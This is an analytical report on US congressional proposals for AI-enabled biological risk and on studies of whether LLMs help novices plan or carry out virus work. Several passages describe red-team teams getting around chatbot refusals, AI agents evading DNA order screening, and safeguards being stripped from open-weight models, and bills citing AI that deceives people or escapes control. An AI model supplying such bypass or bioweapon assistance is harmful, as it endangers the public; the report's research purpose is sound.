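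The lack of reliable tests is a more serious problem for all of these plans. Amodei had warned that without better tests, regulation would become a rubber stamp. S. 5616 gave Commerce a year to produce a test and allowed NIST's AI Safety Institute to help, but each company would run the test on its own model. The office could demand more materials, but the bill did not expressly let it repeat the test with its own staff. A company that wanted a good result could have chosen unskilled testers or given them little time. Since a model could go ahead unless the office objected, a poor test would have been more likely to let a dangerous model through than to stop a harmless one.

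The Center for AI Policy, which had complained that the Senate roadmap contained no legislation, welcomed the bill despite these weaknesses. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the center's director called S. 5616 the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems".

### Compulsory tests without a veto

Hawley and Blumenthal tried a different approach in the next Congress, introducing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model parameters. A company that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas S. 5616 had made $1 million the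 maximum.

This bill would give the hypothetical chatbot a more independent examination. Federal testers with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers would try to get around its refusals, and outside assessors would take part where feasible. But once the company had cooperated, it could release the chatbot even if the chatbot had done badly in testing. The department would give the company a report on the risks and, within 360 days of enactment, use the findings to advise Congress on permanent rules. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

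This order makes sense if nobody yet knows how to write a good standard, because it would give Congress the test results that ASPR could not have demanded under Markey's bill. However, the government could learn of a grave danger and have no power under this bill to act on it. Tests by experts would also not measure how much a model helps beginners.

S. 2938 lists "weaponization" by foreign, terrorist or other adversaries among the risks to study, which would allow a biology test, but it does not mention biological weapons. It gives much more space to AI that deceives people or escapes their control, the danger that MIRI had found missing from Romney's plan. It also asks for options, including nationalization, for responding if AI systems seem likely to exceed human abilities.

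The Chemical Facility Security News blog post *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation, because companies would have to supply information or face penalties. It added that the bill provides no new funding, which could leave the department short of skilled testers. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

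### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals followed in 2026, and most considered a company's finances in addition to, or instead of, its use of computing power. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would base the required audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Commerce Department would license the auditors instead of the developers, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply earlier than S. 5616, which dealt only with release.

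Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the act covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing and a company that provides it to customers took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly released model has earned nothing, so the revenue requirement appears to exempt it at launch.

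Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require large developers to test their models and submit to regular outside reviews, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

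In 2023, Amodei wanted the law to bar any model that failed its safety tests. His company's draft would instead let a model go ahead unless the government won in court. Court review would give companies some protection against an arbitrary regulator, but the hypothetical chatbot shows that the standard could be hard for the government to meet. If the chatbot helped an extra 3 beginners in 100 complete one laboratory step, that would not by itself prove that an attack was near, even if many such improvements together made one more likely.

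In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models. In 2023, Cruz had opposed requiring prior approval for new AI. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to require independent audits and have the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

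Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Hickenlooper, who had sponsored the voluntary DNA screening bill in 2023, named strong requirements for outside evaluation among his priorities for the new Congress. Cruz told WFTV that he hoped the parties would find common ground on "catastrophic risk".

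## Which provisions moved, and why most stopped

Ten proposals on AI-enabled biological threats or the DNA orders an attacker might place came before the 118th Congress outside the annual defense bill. Five cleared a committee, but neither chamber voted on any of them. The provisions that became law were part of the defense act for fiscal year 2025.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would have required | Furthest stage | Last action |
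|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2399 and H.R. 4704, risk assessment | Markey, Budd; Eshoo, Crenshaw | ASPR assesses whether AI could help develop biological or chemical weapons | In committee | July 2023 |
| S. 2346, preparedness strategy | Budd, Markey | HHS writes a strategy within 180 days | In committee | July 2023 |
| H.R. 4702 and Senate companion, Securing Gene Synthesis Act | Eshoo; Markey | DNA suppliers screen orders | In committee | July 2023 |
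| S. 2356, Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act | Hickenlooper, Budd | HHS updates voluntary screening guidance | In committee | July 2023 |
| S. 2333, sections 405 and 407 | Casey, Romney, Sanders, Cassidy | Voluntary screening guidance, and a National Academies study of AI | Reported | 6 September 2023 |
| H.R. 9194, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Caraveo, McCormick | NIST develops screening standards | Approved by committee | 11 September 2024 |
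| H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Cosponsors from both parties | A federal center evaluates AI systems | Approved by committee | 11 September 2024 |
| S. 4664, Department of Energy AI Act | Manchin, Murkowski | The Energy Department evaluates AI risks, including CBRN threats | Reported | 21 November 2024 |
| S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell, Young and others | A voluntary testing institute, and a program that tests for CBRN threats | Reported | 18 December 2024 |
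| S. 5616, Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Commerce reviews the largest models and can prohibit their release | In committee | 19 December 2024 |
| Defense act, section 236 | Part of the defense bill | Defense Department pilot program on AI in biotechnology | Enacted | 23 December 2024 |
| Defense act, section 1069 | Part of the defense bill | Defense Department reviews its biodefense, including against attacks that use AI | Enacted | 23 December 2024 |

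Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework is not in the table because they did not turn it into a bill in that Congress.

### The bills for a federal testing body

By 2024 the Commerce Department had an AI Safety Institute within NIST, but no law required it to exist. Two bills would have written such a body into law, and a third would have created a testing program at the Department of Energy.

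Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the Senate's version, S. 4178, with Todd Young and others in April 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee voted to report a rewritten version on 31 July, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The institute's mission would have been to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The committee weakened the institute's role in testing: the original bill listed regular evaluations of what models could do among its functions, while the new version had it "supporting" red teaming.

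The biological testing was in a separate program that the heads of NIST and the Energy Department would have run together. Section 102 of the reported text of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have required them to give priority to assessing AI systems for several dangers, including "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards". They could have used classified facilities at the national laboratories. They would also have had to consider whether the tests could apply to AI that was trained mainly on biological sequences and might help create "a pandemic or biological weapon". This wording sets no minimum size, so it would have covered the biological design tools that S. 5616 mostly missed. However, officials could have met the requirement by considering the question and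 deciding that the tests did not apply.

Section 101 would not have required any company to submit a model. It gave the institute no new enforcement powers and had it work from information that was public or that companies volunteered. Only the company and the institute could have seen a company's confidential material, and the institute could have given other agencies only combined data with the names removed. These terms might have made a company more willing to share a worrying test result. But if the result showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the institute apparently could not have passed it on to ASPR or the intelligence agencies.

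Joe Manchin of West Virginia, then an independent, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the Energy Department bill, S. 4664. The Senate Energy Committee advanced it on 19 November 2024, according to AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The department would have run a program to "evaluate and mitigate" AI risks, starting by classifying them. The bill's text lists AI's ability to help generate CBRN threats, deceive people and act against their intentions among the risks to be classified. The department would also have developed AI to predict and counter biological and chemical threats.

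The bill named five officials for the department to consult, from Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the intelligence agencies, but not the Secretary of HHS. As introduced, it authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years for this and the department's other AI work. The committee removed that figure from the section that sets up the program.

In the House, H.R. 9497 would have created a center to research and evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. Its statement of purpose names no particular threat. The bill had three Republican and eight Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The House Science Committee approved it on 11 September 2024, two days after its introduction, along with eight other AI bills. All nine passed by voice vote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House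 SS&T Committee* (2024). A voice vote does not record how each member voted. It suggests that few members objected strongly, but it does not show how many would have worked to pass the bill.

Committee staff told FedScoop that the House and Senate bills for a testing body were "fairly different". Even if both chambers had passed their own versions that autumn, they would have had to agree on one text before January.

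### What became law

Section 236, the biotechnology pilot program, replaced the House's plan for testing AI models trained on biological data. That plan was section 221 of a May 2024 subcommittee draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) and section 241 of the defense bill the House passed. No other proposal for testing biological AI came as close to becoming law in that Congress.

Section 1069 requires the Secretary of Defense to complete a first review of the department's biodefense by the end of 2026 and a second by the end of 2029. Each review must include recommended improvements. Congress receives a copy within 30 days of completion, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex, according to AGORA. The sponsors of S. 2346 had wanted a strategy from HHS within 180 days, but Congress instead gave the Defense Department two years to review its own preparations.

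Section 225 could matter for biosecurity, although its main instruction does not mention biology. As quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the section directs a council of senior Defense Department officials to identify AI models that "could pose a national security risk if accessed by an adversary" and to develop ways of keeping adversaries from getting them. Matheny had warned about stolen American models in 2023. The council can also recommend legislation to Congress, according to ETO, the group that runs AGORA. The council has no stated power over the companies that own the models.

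Congress passed the intelligence authorization act as part of the same law. The act requires a strategy on biotechnology threats that pays particular attention to supply chain weaknesses, according to the National Law Review's *FY 2025 NDAA Includes Biotechnology Provisions* (2025). Those weaknesses are a different problem from the risk of a novice using a chatbot to cause biological harm.

These provisions all assign work to defense or intelligence agencies, and none requires an AI developer to test a model or a DNA supplier to screen an order.

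### The House task force

On 17 December 2024, the week before the defense act became law, the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence published a 273-page report with more than 150 findings and recommendations. The task force found little evidence to justify restricting open models, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. It urged Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and also evaluate the risk that people would use AI for CBRN threats.

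The Center for AI Policy praised much of the report but complained that the word "catastrophic" appeared only once, in a footnote. It also thought the discussion of CBRN threats implicitly assumed that AI would never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states in making such weapons. That interpretation fits poorly with the report's recommendation to keep evaluating the risk, since members who were sure that AI could never help would have had no reason to evaluate it.

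A better criticism is that the task force asked for evidence just as the bills that might have produced it were about to lapse. There was little evidence in 2024 partly because few people had looked for it, and most of the controlled studies were small or unfinished.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings matched its own preference for industry-specific rules. Such rules are awkward for addressing biological misuse, because the developer of a general chatbot does not belong to the health or biotechnology industry.

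### Why the rest stopped

About one bill in seventy became law in the 118th Congress. If each of these ten proposals had had that average chance, independently of the others, the probability that all ten would fail would have been (69/70)^10, or about 87 percent, so their failure is not very surprising. The failure of the five that cleared a committee needs more explanation, since such bills usually become law more often than average.

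AI bills that had little to do with biology also failed to become law. The same House committee approved the CREATE AI Act, on shared research computing, on the same day as H.R. 9497, and Schumer's group endorsed it. John Thune, the Republican who later became Senate majority leader, sponsored a broader AI accountability bill that the Senate Commerce Committee reported on 18 December 2024, according to GovInfo's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). Much of what stopped the biosecurity bills was therefore probably not specific to biosecurity.

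The congressional records list dates and votes but rarely include reasons, so most explanations are inferences. A shortage of floor time fits the dates of the testing bills well. The Commerce Committee took 20 weeks to file S. 4178 after voting on it, and by then the Congress had 16 days left. The bill was number 725 on the Senate's calendar, and hundreds of measures had been added before it, though the Senate had already dealt with many of them. Lack of time is a poorer explanation for S. 2333, which sat on the calendar for almost 16 months while members argued over drugs and money, and it does not explain why four of the July 2023 bills never got a markup of their own.

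Divided control of Congress mattered most for the pandemic bill, because the two parties wrote incompatible versions in the two chambers. The other proposals had sponsors from both parties, with the possible exception of the Senate's Securing Gene Synthesis Act. After Republicans took control of both chambers and the White House in January 2025, the strategy bill still didn't move, and the DNA standards bill took more than a year just to pass the House. This is only a rough test of how much divided control mattered, because Republicans were not necessarily keen on these bills.

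The choice of legislative vehicle is a better supported explanation. Sections 405 and 407 depended on a renewal that Congress could postpone with short extensions, whereas the defense act passes every year, and the provisions in it became law. The comparison is imperfect because the enacted provisions were also mild and concerned agencies that the defense committees already oversee. The testing plan survived negotiations only in a substantially different form.

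Jurisdiction was split among committees, and their bills assigned the work to different agencies. The HELP Committee's bills gave it to HHS, the Energy Committee's to the Energy Department, and the House Science Committee's largely to NIST. S. 4178 and S. 4664 would both have involved the Energy Department in assessing CBRN threats from AI, but through different programs. No record shows that a dispute between committees blocked any of these bills. But no single chair was responsible for the whole problem, and each committee had other priorities.

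President Biden's executive order of October 2023 could have made the risk assessment bill seem unnecessary. It called for a report to the President on which AI models might pose CBRN risks, with recommendations on their use. The Department of Homeland Security finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, about six months after the order, and published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. Section 407 would have given the National Academies two years. According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), the report described AI as able to both strengthen and endanger biosecurity.

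Biden's executive order may have reduced the urgency for some members, but it cannot have started the delay, because the risk assessment bill had already gone three months without a markup when he signed it. Markey and Inglesby both wanted Congress to build on the order, and senators introduced all three testing and oversight bills after it.

Critics of the Senate roadmap blamed industry influence for its lack of binding rules. The record on individual bills gives limited support to that explanation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all endorsed H.R. 9497, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), but it never got a floor vote. The proposed studies and strategies placed no burden on AI companies. S. 5616, the only bill in the table that placed duties on AI developers, was introduced 15 days before the Congress ended, too late for lobbying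 to have decided its fate. Industry may have had more influence earlier, on what members were willing to propose. H.R. 9497 would have created a research and evaluation center, which a company could support while opposing a licensing requirement.

Doubts about the evidence could explain why so few members sponsored licensing or mandatory tests. They are a much poorer explanation for why the study bills failed, since a member who thought the evidence was weak had a good reason to vote for a study. More likely, nobody needed the study urgently enough to spend floor time on it or to give up something else in exchange.

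### What Congress took up again

In 2025 and 2026, members reintroduced the preparedness strategy and the DNA standards bill, and proposed new versions of mandatory screening and federal testing. FedScoop noted that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their compulsory testing bill as President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centered approach.

Hearings also continued. In December 2025, Pannu testified specifically about biological AI models, which had been a side issue in most of the 2023 hearings.

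Two foreign policy bills also advanced. On 26 March 2026, House members voted in committee to report the Biodefense Diplomacy Enhancement Act by 46 to 0 and the Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act by 45 to 0, according to Legilist's *Chemical and biological weapons*. Their titles suggest that both concern relations with other countries, a subject on which the two parties agreed more easily than on rules for American companies.

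The annual defense act remained the most dependable way to enact such provisions. The fiscal year 2026 act, which Trump signed in December 2025, treats biotechnology as a source of national strength, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026). The biotechnology commission that Young chaired had called the field the "next battlefield" in competition with China. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee has a section titled "Biological Data for Artificial Intelligence".

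## How the warnings compare with later evidence

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. The forecast had four parts that later research can test separately: AI models would supply knowledge that search engines and textbooks lack, this would help people without expertise, it would help with real laboratory work, and all of this would happen by 2025 or 2026. The first part has held up best. The largest laboratory trial found little benefit for beginners, but it used the models of mid-2025. By then developers had also begun adding safeguards, which make the forecast harder to judge.

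### Studies of the 2023 models

The month before Amodei testified, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested what chatbots would tell someone who wanted to cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science. Each group had an hour with several chatbots, including GPT-4. The chatbots named candidate viruses and pointed to published methods and suppliers. Two groups got around occasional refusals with tricks that are easy to find online, and the third met no refusals.

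Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. Their classroom exercise does not support such a strong claim, because no group worked with a search engine alone to show how much the chatbots added, and nobody attempted any of the steps in a laboratory. They described the exercise as qualitative and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. This was probably the MIT study that Russell cited to senators that December.

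RAND's experiment compared teams with and without an LLM, which the MIT exercise did not do. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, assigned each of 12 teams of three researchers to one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an LLM from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan of attack. Experts scored the biology and the operations of each plan from 1 to 9.

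The overall score was the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations got 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 2.88. The geometric mean is the better choice because good logistics cannot make up for biology that does not work.

Plans by the internet-only teams scored 3.52 on average, and plans by the teams with an LLM scored 3.30. If LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time (*p* = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Alstott had told senators four months earlier that existing models could already assist an attacker, but his organization's study found no sign that they improved the planning.

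Casagrande told senators in December 2023 that teams with an LLM planned the operational side significantly better. If he was describing the same experiment, the results in the final report also differ from his testimony. Teams with one of the two models matched or beat the internet-only team on operations in all four scenarios, but teams with the other model did worse in two of them.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect from LLM access, especially since a team's makeup seemed to matter more. RAND ran three extra teams to examine the role of makeup. Two had an LLM but little experience with LLMs or biology, and they produced the worst and third-worst plans of all 15. The third, which was skilled at getting around safeguards, produced the best plan, though it got its biology mainly from carefully reading published papers. Its plan also did not go through the formal review,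 which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

RAND announced that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) wrote that this may be an overstatement, because RAND's study had examined only planning. The study also measured the models and their safeguards together, since one of the two models refused many detailed questions.

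Later that month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study of 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks on the stages of an attack, and its graders scored the written answers without knowing who had used the model.

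GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, so their larger gain is weak evidence against the idea that LLMs mainly help beginners. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had expected, so the study provides little evidence about true novices.

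Unlike the tests in the GPT-4 system card, the controlled study found no time savings, but its tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each, which left little time to save. Participants' search histories showed that detailed instructions and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online than OpenAI had anticipated, even for quite dangerous agents. This supports Murdick's view that the information barrier was already low.

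Neither controlled study refutes Amodei's warning. He had called the help from 2023 models unreliable, so a small or undetectable effect is about what one would expect.

### Knowledge, and what beginners can do with it

The models improved a great deal over the next two years. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading LLMs came to outscore human experts on tests of biological knowledge, developing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting failed experiments. One test in use, the Virology Capabilities Test, uses questions that experts wrote in technical language.

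Models have also done well at practical work on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and getting past DNA screening. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks, though they were weaker on a task that needed new reasoning instead of published knowledge. Titus had wanted to know in 2023 whether AI could evade screening more easily than experts could, and in this test it could.

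Beginners can use some of this ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarizes a 2026 study of eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The study is apparently the paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and others that *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, dates to late February. The ratio alone does not show how often the novices were right, because it would fit a rise from 5 to 21 percent or from 20 to 83 percent.

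Amodei was therefore largely right that models would supply expert knowledge, and partly right that people without expertise could use it. But he warned that models might fill in all the missing pieces. Anthropic never published its list of those pieces, so outsiders cannot check whether any are still missing.

Matheny worried less about beginners than about states using AI to design new pathogens. The Hindustan Times reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete virus genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that killed bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, and the designers were experts with a laboratory. Still, in 2023 the idea that AI could design a whole working virus was mostly conjecture.

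### Beginners in a real laboratory

Research on hands-on work started later. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory began studying in July 2024 how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard experiments such as growing cells. Inglesby and Pannu, who both testified to Congress, co-wrote the article.

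The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. All participants could use a stocked laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in the basics of using LLMs.

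The participants attempted five tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | No significant difference |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (*p* = 0.059) |
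| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | Significant (*p* = 0.025) |
| Chance of success on a typical task, estimated afterwards | | | 1.42 times as high with LLMs (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The last row needs some caution. So few people completed the core tasks that Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. The interval runs from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than doubling it, so it includes no effect. In their model, the probability that LLMs help is about 86 percent. People with LLMs also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

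For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That ratio would raise the internet group's completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 8.7 percent, an increase of about 2 percentage points. The interval corresponds to a range from a 2-point decrease to a 9-point increase.

The trial could easily have missed an effect of this size. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without LLMs and 40.4 percent with them, and outside forecasters had expected 12 and 27 percent. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

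The trial is still strong evidence against the most alarming reading of the forecast. Of the 77 people who could use the best models from three leading companies, 73 failed to complete the core tasks, even though they worked in a laboratory that was already equipped. If the models had filled in every missing piece, far more than four people should have succeeded. An attacker might work longer than eight weeks of half days, but would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not test.

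Five people in the internet group, or about one in 15, completed the core tasks without any AI. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. But the trial's tasks were simpler than a real project, and nobody had to combine them.

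### Why knowledge tests and laboratory trials disagree

One explanation is that the tests measure what a model can tell an expert. An expert knows what to ask and often notices a wrong answer, while a beginner may do neither. In the trial, people with LLMs asked for their first materials sooner than people without them, but were about as likely to ask for the wrong ones.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Zuckerberg had mentioned YouTube when he defended Llama 2 in 2023, and the trial suggests that comparisons between chatbots and the rest of the internet should include video.

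The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to a model, though a photograph can show what has gone wrong with an experiment. Yet people who used LLMs more were not clearly better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

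The fourth explanation is that the models were wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the LLMs and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, including on which materials and methods to use. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding beginners back.

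The reason beginners failed matters for the dispute between Alstott and Murdick. A better chatbot would help them little if they failed only because they lacked manual skill. If they failed partly because the chatbot gave them wrong information, accurate information was still hard for them to get in 2025, and a better model could supply it. Both problems clearly existed, but the trial was not designed to measure how much each contributed.

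### Why the 2025 trial does not settle 2026

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived in the trial's seventh week, too late to affect most of the work. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended and warned against using them to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

Rodriguez and colleagues show that 2026 models give correct advice on points that mid-2025 models got wrong. This is good evidence that incorrect advice has become a smaller obstacle. Only another trial could measure how many more beginners would now succeed, because someone with correct advice can still contaminate the cells.

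The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable cautioned that testing one model by itself may understate what a determined user could do, because people can move between models and link them to other software. They wanted tests that resemble real use and keep pace with new releases. They also suggested publishing the main findings while sharing sensitive details only with selected people, which would have addressed one complaint about Anthropic's 2023 study.

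*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial in which novices used either the new model Beam or the existing model Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Beam gave less help on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was also small, covered only one virus and included an extreme result. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

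That conclusion goes too far. A comparison with an existing model, which S. 5616 would also have allowed, does not show whether either model is better than a search engine. Low scores with both models would suggest that neither helps much, but the study is too small to establish that.

Better evidence may come from Britain, which set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in November 2026 with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Hindustan Times reported. The lab is meant partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The two companies have an interest in its findings and could provide up to two thirds of its funding.

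### Safeguards and the dates

In his written testimony, Amodei predicted a substantial risk only if developers and governments did not adopt appropriate safeguards. Developers began adding stronger safeguards just before the period his prediction covered. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced Claude Opus 4 as the company's first release under a stricter standard, which is meant to make models harder to steal or misuse for catastrophic harm. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary standard.

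Anthropic's policy required stricter protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. It could no longer show this for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model needed the protections. The next month, OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's "High" level of biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI applied its "High" rating for biology and chemistry in July. The company wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards.

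These decisions came about two years after the testimony, close to the early end of Amodei's range. They show that two leading developers considered the danger serious enough to take precautions, but they don't measure the danger itself. Anthropic's decision is also weak confirmation of Amodei's forecast, because the same company made both.

Events that occur with safeguards in place provide little evidence of what the models could do without them. The Cambridge trial came closer to the condition in Amodei's forecast because its models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Its modest result is therefore better evidence about the forecast than any record of what people have done with protected chatbots.

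Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a fair score would have to consider the best of these models separately from those that companies keep on their own servers.

The known cases of suspected misuse involve trained people. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had broken its rules in ways that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, according to *AI让生物武器更易研发*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. All the users were researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic closed their accounts. An expert quoted in the article points out that harmful and ordinary research often look alike, so the cases do not prove that anyone meant to make a weapon. They fit the idea that AI helps people who already have skills, but a company may also find a specialist's questions easier to spot than a beginner's.

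A lack of attacks would not prove the forecast wrong either. In RAND's study, 36 of almost 210,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years used biological weapons, and the typical biological attack killed nobody. Suppose AI raised the yearly chance of a large biological attack tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of two years without one would still be 0.99², or about 98 percent.

Amodei was roughly right about when models would acquire expert knowledge and when developers would have trouble ruling out the danger. The best evidence from the summer of 2025 suggests that models had not yet filled in all the missing pieces for beginners. No public study shows that they had done so by July 2026, so whether they did in the intervening year is unknown. The broader forecast in his spoken statement has much less support than the one he submitted in writing.
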